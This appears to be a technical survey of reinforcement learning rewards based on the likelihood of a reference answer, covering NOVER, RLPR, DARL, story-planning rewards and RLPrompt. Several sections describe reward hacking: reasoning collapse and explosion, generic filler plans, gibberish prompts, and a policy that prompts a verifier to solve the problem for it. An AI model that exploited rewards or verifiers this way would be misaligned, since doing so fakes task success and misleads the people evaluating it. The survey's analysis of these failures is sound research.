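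$$R=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_t w_t\big[\pi(a_t\mid x,y,a_{<t})-\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})\big]\Big),\qquad w_t\propto-\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a baseline model, such as the policy from just before the update, that predicts the answer without any reasoning. Subtracting its score alone would change nothing, since the score is the same for the whole group. But with the cutoff at zero, if every chain of thought in a group is worse than none, they all get a reward of zero, and training no longer favors the shortest one for hurting the prediction least. Wang and colleagues mainly credit the weights. They argue that with a plain average over tokens, easy tokens dominate the reward, and trivial reasoning is enough to predict those.

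With the plain average of token probabilities, the reasoning quickly became short and repetitive. With the weighted reward, it stayed long, and an AI judge rated it higher. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56.2 across nine benchmarks with the weighted reward, 50.8 with the plain average and 46.0 with SFT. The largest gain over SFT was on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the score rose from 29.0 to 76.0.

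On this data, the policy that stopped reasoning converged to a worse solution than the one that continued. The comparison does not apply directly to proofs, because many of the benchmarks have short answers, for which reasoning was already known to help. The weights also apply to the supervised term, so some of the improvement may come from extra training on difficult tokens.

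## NOVER and RLPR, two methods with corrections built in

Two methods from 2025, NOVER and RLPR, also reward a policy for making a reference answer probable, but each adds several corrections to keep training stable. Both teams tested their method with some of these corrections removed.

In both methods, the policy writes its reasoning and then an answer. The scorer replaces that answer with the reference answer before computing the reward, so the policy's own answer is never scored. Training still makes the whole response more or less likely, so it can reinforce a bad answer that follows high-scoring reasoning.

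### NOVER's reward and its lagging scorer

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NOVER*, base the reward on what they call reasoning perplexity. It is the perplexity of the reference answer $a$ after the reasoning $y$, with an extra factor $N$ in the exponent:

$$P=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|a|\,N(|y|)}\sum_t\log p_S(a_t\mid x,y,a_{<t})\Big),\qquad N(|y|)=\max(1,\,1+\log|y|)$$

The factor is meant to reduce a length bias, but as printed it favors long reasoning. Suppose the reference answer has a mean log-likelihood of −1.0 per token after both 100 and 1,000 tokens of reasoning. $N$ is 5.6 for the shorter reasoning and 7.9 for the longer, so the reasoning perplexities are 1.20 and 1.13. The longer reasoning scores better even though it makes the reference answer no more likely. To match its score, the shorter reasoning would have to raise the mean log-likelihood to −0.71.

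The scorer, which Liu and colleagues call the proxy, starts as a copy of the policy. Every 100 updates, its weights become a mixture of 90% old weights and 10% current policy weights. They chose this over a frozen scorer because the policy drifts away from a frozen one, making its scores unreliable. The scorer still lags far behind the policy, with about 35% of the mixture coming from the starting model after 1,000 updates. The lagging copy that Hatamizadeh and colleagues used changes at almost the same rate.

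Liu and colleagues reward each output by its perplexity rank among the outputs for the same prompt, because improvements in perplexity varied so much in size between samples that training became unstable. (They also prove that a shared baseline, like the one Gurung and Lapata used, cancels in the group-relative advantage.) On open-ended tasks, the best of eight outputs gets 1, the next 7/8, and so on down to 1/8. On tasks with one right answer, the best gets 1 and the others get 0. Ranking prevents one extreme perplexity from dominating an update, but it ignores how much better one output is than another. If eight chains of thought are all useless and their perplexities differ only slightly, one of them still gets the full reward.

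An efficiency reward discourages long reasoning. It equals the fraction of the other outputs that have both higher reasoning perplexity and more tokens than the chain of thought being scored. Deleting the reasoning earns no efficiency reward unless it also makes the reference answer more predictable.

Finally, an output gets a reward of 1 for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags. If the format is wrong, it gets no reward, however good its perplexity. All three terms have equal weight, so a correctly formatted output earns between 1 and 3.

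### Reasoning explosion and reasoning collapse

To see which parts mattered, Liu and colleagues tracked the length of the outputs in runs with incomplete versions of the method.

| Parts in use | What happened |
|---|---|
| Format reward and ranked perplexity | reasoning explosion or reasoning collapse |
| The same, with the scorer kept in step | far fewer problems, but occasional explosions late in training |
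| Efficiency reward and strict format condition added | repeated failures, each followed by partial recovery |
| Full method | stable length |

In an explosion, the outputs became too long and garbled, and they broke the format. In a collapse, the policy wrote almost no reasoning, sometimes just a keyword naming the problem's academic field. Liu and colleagues plot the lengths without giving exact numbers and report no accuracy for the incomplete versions, so it isn't clear how much damage each failure did.

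These runs don't isolate the effect of each part. The third version added two parts at once and apparently left out scorer synchronization. The strict format condition has an obvious role, because without it a garbled output loses only the format reward and can still earn the reward for low perplexity.

Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to a mismatch between the scorer and the policy. The length factor is another possible cause of the explosions, since it lets a chain of thought improve its rank by getting longer. A run without the factor would test this. The length factor can't explain the collapses, because it should have discouraged them.

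During the explosions, NOVER's outputs became garbled even though its target was fixed. This also counts against an argument in a later paper. *OPERA* (2026), which rewards lower perplexity of a reference answer, argues that a policy can't benefit from babbling because the reward depends on a fixed target.

Liu and colleagues' project page lists preventing reward hacking among NOVER's main results. They support this with the comparison of training curves and a statement that the full method ran for over 200,000 steps without an explosion or a collapse. The runs behind the accuracy figures lasted at most 5,000 steps and usually ended sooner, when the validation reward stopped improving. Stable length rules out the two failures they had already seen, but a policy could exploit the reward without changing length.

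The accuracy results make a large hidden exploit less likely. Qwen2.5-7B's average across seven tasks rose from 31.1% to 47.3%, compared with 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. The tasks included general reasoning, translation and story writing, and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones. Results with other models were more mixed. Mistral-7B gained 4.1 and 2.3 points on two sets of reasoning questions and lost 0.8 points on a third.

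NOVER did worse than supervised fine-tuning on FANToM (23.4% versus 29.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model). This test includes questions with no answer, such as what a character thought of a conversation she had missed. The policy rarely wrote that a question was unanswerable, so training had few such responses to reinforce.

A comparison with other kinds of scorer gives more direct evidence about exploits. Liu and colleagues trained policies on WebInstruct, a collection of questions from many subjects, with rewards from models that read the policy's answer and judged it:

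| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Specially trained verifier model | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, lenient instructions | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, strict instructions | training failed | 21.6 |
| NOVER | 28.1 | 36.6 |

With the lenient judge, the policy learned to give rough ideas instead of precise answers. With the verifier model, it outlined the first steps and prompted the verifier to finish the calculation. The verifier then solved the problem instead of judging the answer, and rewarded the policy. NOVER prevents this exploit because its scorer only computes the probability of a fixed text and doesn't generate any.

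### Why RLPR averages token probabilities

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the policy itself as the scorer, with its current weights. The reward starts from the mean probability of the reference tokens:

$$r=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_t \pi(a_t\mid x,y,a_{<t})$$

VeriFree multiplies these probabilities, so a single improbable token can bring the reward close to zero. In an invented example, the reference answer has ten tokens. After good reasoning, nine of them have a probability of 0.9, but the tenth has 0.001 because the policy would have used a synonym. After vague reasoning, all ten have a probability of 0.5.

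| Reasoning | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with one unexpected word | 0.0004 | 0.81 |
| Vague | 0.0010 | 0.50 |

The vague reasoning scores higher than the good reasoning under the product but lower under the mean. Taking the tenth root of the product to correct for length would not change the product's ranking.

The mean has the opposite weakness. In a ten-token answer, no single token can change the reward by more than 0.1. This helps if the unexpected token is a synonym, but not if it is the digit that makes the answer right. In longer answers, each token has even less effect on the reward.

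Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, examined long reference answers and found that typically only 2–3% of the tokens depended noticeably on the reasoning. In one example, a policy had to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper. In one chain of thought it correctly worked out that a section had moved, and in another it gave up. The sum of the token scores was higher for the second, because the first had made the token "2" less likely. In simulations, averaging probabilities worked better than averaging their logarithms, but the other tokens still obscured the effect of the few informative ones. Xu and colleagues therefore give more weight to tokens whose probability varies widely between outputs for the same prompt.

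### The cutoff and the filter

RLPR makes two further changes to the reward. It first subtracts $r'$, the score of the reference answer without any reasoning, and clips the result:

$$\hat r=\min\big(1,\,\max(0,\;r-r')\big)$$

If the answer scores 0.60 without reasoning, chains of thought that change its score to 0.40, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.70 receive rewards of 0, 0, 0.02 and 0.10. As in the reward of Wang and colleagues, the subtraction matters only because of the cutoff at zero. The upper limit never applies, because $r$ can't exceed 1. Training treats $\hat r$ as a fixed number, so there is no supervised term.

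The other change removes prompts whose outputs all earn similar rewards. Yu and colleagues discard a prompt if the standard deviation of its rewards falls below a threshold, which follows a moving average because the typical spread shifts during training. They intended this filter to remove questions that are too easy or too hard. It should also remove many near-ties, where dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences.

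The RLPR paper trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 77,000 non-mathematical questions and then left out one correction at a time. TheoremQA questions require applying a theorem, and Minerva questions are quantitative science problems.

| Version | TheoremQA (%) | Minerva (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without subtraction and cutoff | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without the filter | 52.5 | 55.1 |
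| Product instead of mean | 33.5 | 34.2 |

With the product, the policy ended up worse than before training. Yu and colleagues don't describe what it wrote, so the cause could have been an exploit or very noisy updates. The other two corrections each added 1.4 to 2.9 points. Each score averages two evaluations rather than several training runs, so part of these smaller differences may be chance.

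The full method averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for training on the same questions with a rule-based check of the answers. The lead was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 42.3% against 38.5%.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the mean probability without the cutoff or the filter, and it worked well for short math answers. Greedy accuracy was 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than with an exact-match reward, and the reasoning stayed about the same length for Llama and roughly doubled for Qwen. But the reasoning collapsed on proofs and everyday requests, so averaging alone doesn't prevent this when answers are long. The cutoff at zero might help, as it may have for Wang and colleagues, but neither team tested the full method on proofs.

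### How well RLPR's reward resists exploits

Yu and colleagues tested how well the reward separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Human annotators marked eight responses to each of 100 questions, 50 of them mathematical. The researchers then measured AUC, the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one. On the general questions, a rule-based check reached 0.61 and a trained verifier model 0.69. The mean probability reached about 0.90, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards.

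They also tested whether the reward correlated with response length. The correlation averaged −0.06 and was statistically significant for only 8% of the prompts. With eight responses per prompt, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant, so this test would miss moderate effects. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used 1,000 responses per problem for a similar test.

Both tests used responses from an existing model that had never trained on this reward. The tests are good evidence that the reward works on ordinary text, but training pushes a policy toward unusual text that scores well. Yu and colleagues' only evidence for that situation is stable training curves. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three prompt templates, and response length settled at a similar level each time, without a collapse in variety. VeriFree lost 8 points with one of the templates.

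Xu and colleagues did see a related reward fail. They used the training run's reference policy as the scorer and scored only the reference text. In some groups, none of the outputs meaningfully revised the paragraph, yet they still received clearly different advantages, and the model eventually collapsed. Xu and colleagues added yes-or-no criteria for the policy's own answers and skipped any group in which too few answers met them.

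### Rewards tied to the reference's wording

These rewards measure the probability of one particular string of words, regardless of how the token probabilities are combined. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, give the example of the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?" with the reference answer "No". Sound reasoning might lead a policy to write "Quantum physics is not deterministic" instead, which could make the token "No" improbable and give the reasoning a low score. Averaging the token probabilities reduces the penalty for a synonym in a long answer but can't help with a one-word answer. Gupta and Joshi conclude that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

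Liu and colleagues offer an example in NOVER's favor that illustrates the problem. A question asked how the body eliminates excess cholesterol, and the reference answer named "the gastrohepatic cycle" as the main mechanism. The response with the better reasoning perplexity, 1.41, used the same phrase but wrongly said that bile acids are produced in the small intestine. The other response, at 1.52, correctly said that they are produced in the liver and described their excretion, but was wrong about dietary fiber. Agreement with the reference on fiber may explain part of the difference. The shared phrase probably helped too, although a response can use it and still get the physiology wrong.

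Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that such rewards make a policy overfit to the reference and lose variety, especially in writing. DARL, published in January 2026, adds a bonus to RLPR's mean probability. The policy, again its own scorer, computes the mean token probability of the reference answer, $r(a)$, and of the answer it wrote itself, $r(b)$, after the same reasoning:

$$R=(1-\beta)\,r(a)+\beta\,\Delta\cdot\mathbf 1\Big[\Delta\le\frac{r(a)}{\gamma}\Big],\qquad \Delta=\max\big(r(a)-r(b),\,0\big)$$

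With the default settings of $\beta=0.01$ and $\gamma=10$, the policy's answer earns a bonus if its probability score is up to 10% lower than the reference's. If the reference scores 0.80, an answer at 0.74 earns a bonus and one at 0.70 does not. Huang and colleagues assume that an answer this close in probability is probably also correct. Nothing checks this, and a policy that is uncertain whether the answer is 12 or 13 may assign both about the same probability.

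The bonus is at most 0.001. Dividing by the standard deviation could make it noticeable in groups with nearly tied rewards, but if DARL keeps RLPR's filter, the filter removes many of those groups.

The reported gains are nevertheless large. On seven tests of logic, programming and writing, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.5 with DARL and 37.0 with RLPR. A control run by Huang and colleagues, with the bonus set to zero, suggests that most of this difference has another cause:

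| Training | Logic puzzles in English | HumanEval+ (programming) | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR, as in the main comparison | 31.9 | 59.1 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| DARL with the bonus set to zero | 42.4 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 59.2 |
| DARL | 43.9 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 62.6 |

The bonus accounts for only about 3.5 of the nearly 10 points. Larger bonuses, with $\beta$ at 0.05 and 0.1, gave averages of 60.2 and 61.3. Adding the method to VeriFree raised its average on the seven tests from 43.6 to 44.8.

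On six reasoning benchmarks, DARL scored 51.3 and RLPR 50.0. Nearly all of that lead comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. The RLPR scores are identical to those Yu and colleagues published, although the two teams used different models to grade answers. Gupta and Joshi warn that differences in grading models can change a method's score from paper to paper.

Huang and colleagues measured variety in two ways. First, they had DeepSeek-V3 reword the reference answers, checked 2,000 of the rewordings by hand, and found that the DARL policy gave the rewordings a higher log-likelihood than the RLPR policy did. But the DARL policy also gave the original wording a higher log-likelihood, so the result doesn't clearly show a shift away from the reference's phrasing. Second, they compared the policies' entropy. The DARL policy's entropy was higher in the middle of training, but the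 RLPR policy's was still rising at the end, which doesn't fit the complaint that such rewards steadily reduce variety. Neither measure counts how many different answers the policies wrote.

Xiao and colleagues deal with wording by scoring the answer the policy actually gives. For an answer $b$ and chains of thought $y_1,\dots,y_M$ sampled for the same question, the reward is

$$R(b)=\frac{\sum_j \pi(b\mid x,y_j)\,\pi(a\mid x,y_j)}{\sum_j \pi(b\mid x,y_j)}$$

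The policy is the scorer here as well. An answer scores well if the reasoning that makes it likely also makes the reference likely, so a paraphrase can earn credit without matching the reference word for word. A wrong answer can also earn credit if it tends to follow the same reasoning as the right one. For a counting problem whose answer was 14, the reward was 0.752 for "14" and 0.313 for "13". Two Qwen3 models trained on 50,000 general questions averaged higher on six benchmarks with this reward than with VeriFree. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the reward with RLPR.

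## Text written to help another model predict, from generic story plans to unreadable prompts

In RLPR and NOVER, the policy reasons about a question and then answers it. Other methods train a policy to write text only for a second, frozen model, which reads the text and predicts some target. The policy gets a higher reward when the prediction improves. This reward doesn't require the text to make sense to people. In work on fiction, a policy trained this way drifted toward generic remarks about chapters, and older work on prompts produced strings of unrelated words and punctuation.

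### Planning a chapter for a frozen story generator

Gurung and Lapata wanted a policy to plan fiction, where no program can check whether a plan is right. In their task, next-chapter prediction, the policy reads an outline of a whole novel, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on the three main characters, the full previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons about this material and writes a one-paragraph plan for the next chapter. The plan can add a lot of detail, because the synopsis averages only 7.4% of the chapter's length.

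The scorer is a copy of the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, frozen at the start of training. The same copy is also the story generator, which later writes chapters from the plans. The reward rises in steps with $I(c)$, the percentage by which the plan lowers the perplexity of $c$, the chapter the novelist wrote. The last column converts the start of each step into log-likelihood for a chapter of 2,500 tokens, which is about the average length.

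| Improvement | Reward | Log-likelihood gained at the start of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 | – |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 | 25 |
| 2% or more | 1 | 51 |

A plan earns half the maximum reward if it makes the chapter about three and a half times as probable, which is a tiny change for a text this long. Gurung and Lapata used these steps partly to encourage promising plans early on, when large improvements were rare. The untrained policy's plans made the real chapter 0.06% harder to predict on average. The steps also prevent training from magnifying trivial differences between plans when all 16 plans for a chapter fall on the same step, because those plans earn equal rewards. Training probably did magnify such differences with the direct likelihood bonus of Yoon and colleagues.

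Gurung and Lapata used 30 novels published in 2024 or later, which the models were less likely to have seen already. They trained on 22 of the novels, with 1,004 chapters in total, and kept four for validation and four for testing. On the test novels, the trained policy produced a higher average improvement than the untrained one in every genre. The average rose from 0.68% to 1.68% for science fiction and from −0.33% to 0.60% for historical fiction.

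### Which chapters readers preferred

The reward is based on the assumption that a plan which helps the generator predict the real chapter also helps it write a good one. To test this, Gurung and Lapata had the frozen generator write chapters and asked people who work in creative writing to compare them in pairs. Excluding ties, these readers preferred chapters based on the trained policy's plans 76.5% of the time over chapters written without a plan, and 64.7% of the time over chapters based on the untrained policy's plans.

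Each comparison covered only 20 pairs, with one reader per pair. The percentages correspond to 13 wins and 4 losses against no plan, and 11 wins and 6 losses against untrained plans. If readers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that they preferred the trained plans. The benefit was also smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model, where the trained plans won 52.9% of the time against no plan.

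The correlation between reward and preference is better evidence that the reward carried a useful, though not strong, signal about quality. Across 60 pairs, readers tended to prefer the chapter written with a plan more strongly when that plan had made the real chapter more predictable. The rank correlation was 0.33 (p = 0.01).

### Plans that would suit almost any chapter

Readers saw only the finished chapters, so their judgments are little evidence about the plans, some of which had become strange. In one test novel, girls in a home for unmarried mothers cast a spell on their doctor. The untrained policy's plan retold the episode in order and improved the prediction of the real chapter by 1.50%. The trained policy's plan improved it by 2.58%, enough for the full reward. This second plan mentioned the spell briefly, moved on to a reunion between a mother and daughter that apparently belongs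 to the end of the novel, and stated four times that the chapter ends with "a sense of closure".

The scorer rated the plan as a whole, so it isn't clear which sentences helped. The brief mention of the spell may have provided most of the benefit. The repetition may have added little or nothing, but the reward did not discourage it.

The trained policy also copied more from the story material. The share of three-word sequences in its reasoning that did not occur in that material fell from 60.7% before training to 29.8% after. The scorer already had the material in its context, so copying gave it no new facts, although repeating the relevant ones just before the chapter may have made them easier to use. Only a little of this copying carried over to the generated chapters, where 77.2% of three-word sequences were new with trained plans, compared with 77.5% with untrained plans. A looser measure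 of overlap, which counts words that occur in the same order even with gaps between them, rose from 0.282 to 0.306. Gurung and Lapata take this as a sign that the chapters drew more text directly from the story material.

The same group described the problem more bluntly in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, December 2025), which develops a way to replace some of a model's written reasoning with a few internal vectors. They found that policies trained on the original reward repeated themselves heavily and gave generic writing advice, such as that the chapter is interesting, instead of making specific claims about the plot. Such text would have been a poor test of their method because it is so easy to compress.

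Generic remarks make a real chapter more predictable, plausibly because sentences about tension, themes and endings shift the scorer's predictions toward literary prose. That shift would help a little with nearly every token, whatever happens in the chapter. A specific plot claim affects fewer tokens and, unlike generic advice, can get the events wrong. If the plan says the doctor faints but in the novel he vomits, the plan makes the real words less likely.

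### Subtracting the gain for a chapter from another book

The correction follows from this explanation. If a plan contains only generic advice, it should help the scorer predict a chapter from some other novel about as well as the right one. Gurung and colleagues therefore pick a random chapter $c'$ from a different book, measure how much the plan improves its prediction, and subtract half of that from the reward:

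$$R=I(c)-0.5\,I(c')$$

All plans in a group face the same random chapter, so none of them benefits from an easier draw. The subtraction still changes their ranking, because each plan affects the other book's chapter by a different amount. Invented numbers show how:

| Plan | Improvement for the real chapter | Improvement for the other book's chapter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic advice | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
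| Specific plot claims | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Specific claims that clash with the other book | 1.2 | −1.0 | 1.7 |

The subtraction makes the specific plan score higher than the generic one, although generic advice still earns half of its original reward because the weight is 0.5. The last row shows a possible exploit, in which a plan gains reward by making the other book harder to predict, perhaps by repeating the names of this novel's characters. Gurung and colleagues report no such exploit.

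They measured the effect with the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. Macocco and colleagues had found that this ratio tracked fluency much better than perplexity did.

| Reward | Type-token ratio of the reasoning | Type-token ratio of the final plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.072 | 0.046 |
| With the other book's gain subtracted | 0.087 | 0.136 |

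The ratio for the plans almost tripled, while the ratio for the reasoning before them rose by about a fifth. These values must come from many texts pooled, since a single 100-word plan with a ratio of 0.046 would contain fewer than five different words. A low value therefore means that plans for different chapters were similar, as well as that each plan was repetitive. Longer texts also have lower ratios, so part of the difference could come from length.

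The change is visible in two plans for a chapter in which Louise, a suspect in a girl's disappearance, sits in a holding cell while an officer tells her that John Paul has accused her. The policy trained on the original reward covered this in two sentences. It then added about 150 words that repeatedly stated how the chapter ends, called the chapter important, and predicted twice that the reader would be eager to know what happens next. The policy trained with the subtraction wrote a shorter plan. In it, the officer looks down on Louise, she answers with sarcasm to deflect suspicion, and she worries about protecting her brother Jesse from their mother's neglect. The plan still ended with a vague sentence about setting the stage for further revelations.

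It is less certain that the more specific plans led to better chapters. Readers ranked chapters from the policy trained on the corrected reward above those from the untrained model and from several methods for shortening the reasoning. But they did not compare them with chapters from a policy trained on the original reward, so the rankings can't show that the subtraction improved the fiction.

### RLPrompt and its reward

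An earlier policy wrote much stranger text for another model to read. In 2022, a common way to classify text with a language model was to have it fill in a blank. For a movie review, the input might be the review followed by "It was" and a blank, and the answer would depend on whether the model gave a higher probability to "great" or "terrible". *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained the policy to find better words than "It was".

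The policy was distilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, which Deng and colleagues froze except for a small new layer. It wrote prompts of two or five tokens. The scorer was a separate frozen model, usually RoBERTa-large, which read each training example together with the prompt. The reward for a prompt $y$ on a training example $x$ compares the probability of the correct label $a$ with that of the most probable wrong label $b$:

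$$R=\lambda\,\Big[p_S(a\mid x,y)-\max_{b\neq a}\,p_S(b\mid x,y)\Big]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is 200 if the difference is positive, meaning the model classified the example correctly, and 180 if it is negative. Deng and colleagues average the result over all training examples, 16 for each label.

They chose this form because they expected that a policy rewarded simply with the probability of the correct label might find a prompt that makes one label very probable for every input. Suppose a prompt makes "great" more probable than the negative label by 0.98 on every review, and half the reviews are negative. It earns 196 on the positive reviews and −176.4 on the negative ones, an average of 9.8. A prompt that classifies every review correctly by a margin of 0.2 earns 40. In tests on two datasets, training found strong prompts less consistently without the different multipliers.

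Deng and colleagues then rescale the rewards a second time, standardizing them within each group of prompts, as in the group-relative advantage. In a second task, rewriting reviews to change their sentiment, they did this separately for each input because some sentences are much easier to rewrite than others. Without this step, training on that task collapsed easily until they adjusted the reward's scale in another way. Both rescalings concern how well the prompt works, not whether a person could read it.

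### Gibberish that worked on several models

RoBERTa-large averaged 75.8% accuracy on seven text classification datasets with trained five-token prompts, compared with 68.6% with prompts written by people. Many of the trained prompts were gibberish. One prompt for sorting news articles by topic, "imentariesariesaryary", reached 80% accuracy.

Some of the prompts did contain sensible words, such as "absolutely" and "downright", which often appeared in prompts for judging sentiment and plausibly lead into a strong opinion. With "absolutely" as the whole prompt, RoBERTa-large reached 91.7% accuracy on a set of movie reviews. Writing the word twice lowered this to 89.2%, and lowered GPT-2-large's accuracy from 87.8% to 72.3%, so the models did not respond to the word as a reader would.

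Such strings can also work on models other than the one used to train them. Two-token prompts trained with RoBERTa-base reached 88.2% on that model and 89.9% on the larger RoBERTa-large. Prompts trained with GPT-2-medium, a different type of model, reached 82.1% on GPT-2-medium and 90.5% on RoBERTa-large. Prompts trained with large models did much worse on small ones. Because exploits can transfer between models, checking a reward with a second scorer may not expose them.

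Deng and colleagues also tested the effect of requiring fluent prompts by limiting the policy's choice of each token to the 20 to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability at that point. They ran this test on the rewriting task, where the reward is a sum of scores for keeping the content and achieving the new style, rather than a likelihood.

| Prompts for rewriting reviews | Prompt's perplexity under GPT-2 | Joint score for content, style and fluency of the output |
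|---|---|---|
| Trained without restriction | 254,000 | 61.4 |
| Trained with the fluency restriction | 82 | about 47 |
| Best of three written by people | – | 62.3 |

A perplexity of 254,000 is about five times what GPT-2 would have if it gave every token the same probability. The restriction made the prompts readable, as in "I love my life (", but lowered performance by about 14 points.

Good prompts can also be readable. The best human-written prompt, an ordinary request for a more positive or more negative version of the text, scored slightly higher than the gibberish did on average, though the other two scored only 50.5 and 47.4. The best one was also several times as long as the gibberish. Five tokens leave hardly any room for a grammatical instruction, so the 14 points show how much fluency lowers the score at that length.

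### Later work on unreadable prompts

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) examined what such strings consist of. They sampled a model's continuations of ordinary prompts, then used the model's gradients to search for other strings that made the same continuations probable. The objective is again the likelihood of a fixed target, but they optimized it by search instead of with a policy. They did this for 17 open models and for a small model they had trained on children's stories.

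Words that were rare in the training data appeared more often in the gibberish strings than in ordinary prompts. Melamed and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned too little about these words, which would give them an unusually strong effect. As with ordinary prompts, most of a string's influence came from a single token, often a punctuation mark at the end.

A simple classifier could tell gibberish prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy, using a small number of the models' internal activations. In principle, a training run could use such a classifier to reject unreadable text. But in most layers, switching those activations off disrupted ordinary prompts about as much as gibberish, so the activations don't explain how the gibberish works.

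In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) trace the gibberish to the objective. They look for a question $q$ that leads to a given answer $a$, but maximizing $\log P(a\mid q)$ does not account for how likely anyone is to write $q$. As in the work of Yoon and colleagues, Bayes' rule supplies the missing term, here the question's own log-likelihood, $\log P(q)$, which is low for gibberish.

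The test used 371 questions and answers and a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Without this term, a gradient-guided search found unreadable ten-token strings that often made the answer far more probable than the real question did. Adding the term brought the answer's probability close to its value after the real question. But the search had started from random tokens, and its results were still much less fluent than real questions.

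The successful method also changed the starting point. Nando Tezoh and colleagues trained a model to generate a question from an answer and used its output as a first draft. Their algorithm then proposed small edits and accepted or rejected each at random, favoring edits that raised the combined probability of question and answer. The resulting questions were more fluent than those from any other method, and the answer was only slightly less probable after them than after the real question. Tezoh and colleagues also report that starting from such a draft greatly improved the gradient-guided searches.

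Fluent text can still be an exploit. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable instructions unrelated to the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates about tone, ritual or persona, and a filter removed any that contained task-related words. The search then scored the rest by accuracy on training questions, rather than by likelihood, and had the language model vary the best five, over three rounds.

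Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks with these irrelevant prompts, compared with 68.0% using a method that writes prompts for each task and 60.1% using the best general-purpose prompt. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts were about as good as the best alternative. Part of the larger model's gain may come from cleaner answers, because the prompts also told it to respond directly, and its scores with ordinary prompts were surprisingly low on easy school math. Batorski and colleagues also found irrelevant prompts that made models favor the first option of a multiple-choice question or answer with even numbers. In their transfer tests, the effects depended heavily on the model and benchmark, unlike those of RLPrompt's strings.

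### Why one policy wrote bland text and the other gibberish

The story planner and RLPrompt both earned rewards for improving a frozen model's predictions, and neither reward measured whether the text was readable. A KL penalty seems the obvious explanation for why only the story plans stayed readable, since it charges the policy for writing text that the reference model finds improbable. It is also closely related to the repair in *BayesPrompt*. If the reward is $\log P(a\mid q)$ and the reference model is also the scorer, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is

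$$\pi^*(q)\;\propto\;P(q)\,P(a\mid q)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=1$, this is the distribution that Nando Tezoh and colleagues sample from. As $\beta$ decreases, the question's own probability matters less.

Deng and colleagues describe no KL penalty. Gurung and Lapata used one but set its strength to one millionth because the low value gave better results. The default in some software is 0.05. A penalty that weak could not have kept the plans readable. If a 100-token plan were as improbable as RLPrompt's gibberish, the penalty would be at most about 0.001, against a maximum reward of 1. At the default strength, the penalty would be about 62, which would outweigh any reward the gibberish could earn.

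A stronger penalty would probably help less with the repetition, although Gurung and Lapata suggest it might reduce that too. Once a sentence has occurred, the reference model assigns a high probability to a repeat of it, so the repeat adds little to the penalty. If a repeat has ten tokens, each with a probability of 90%, it adds only about 0.05, even at the default strength.

The starting policy is a better explanation. The story planner began as a model that already wrote coherent paragraphs on request. Training can only reinforce what a policy samples, and this one would almost never have sampled a string like "imentariesariesaryary", but it would readily have sampled repetition and stock phrases. RLPrompt's policy was a tiny model with a new, untrained layer just before its output, so it probably wrote poorly from the start. During training it sampled from its 256 most probable tokens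 at each step, which made odd combinations common. The later studies fit this account. Searches that began with random tokens produced gibberish even when the objective favored fluent text, and the search by Batorski and colleagues stayed readable because a language model wrote every candidate.

Length and the number of attempts also differed. A story plan has room for a few useful details and a lot of filler, and the filler doesn't lower the reward if it has no effect on the scorer's predictions. In a five-token prompt, a word needed only for grammar takes up a fifth of the space. RLPrompt tried up to 192,000 samples to find a single prompt for all of a task's examples. The story planner wrote a new plan for each chapter, with 16 attempts each time the chapter came up.

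No experiment has separated these causes. One could train an instruction-following model on RLPrompt's reward, with no KL penalty and no five-token limit. If the starting policy is what matters, the model's prompts should stay readable, at least at first, and they might drift toward fluent but irrelevant instructions like those Batorski and colleagues found.

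## Reviews scored by the information they carry, tested with rephrasing and padding

The reward for story plans needed the novelist's real chapter as its target text. A review of a scientific paper has no such reference, but a paper usually gets several reviews. Peer prediction, a method from economics, gives a review a high score if it helps predict what another reviewer wrote, and neither review has to be exemplary.

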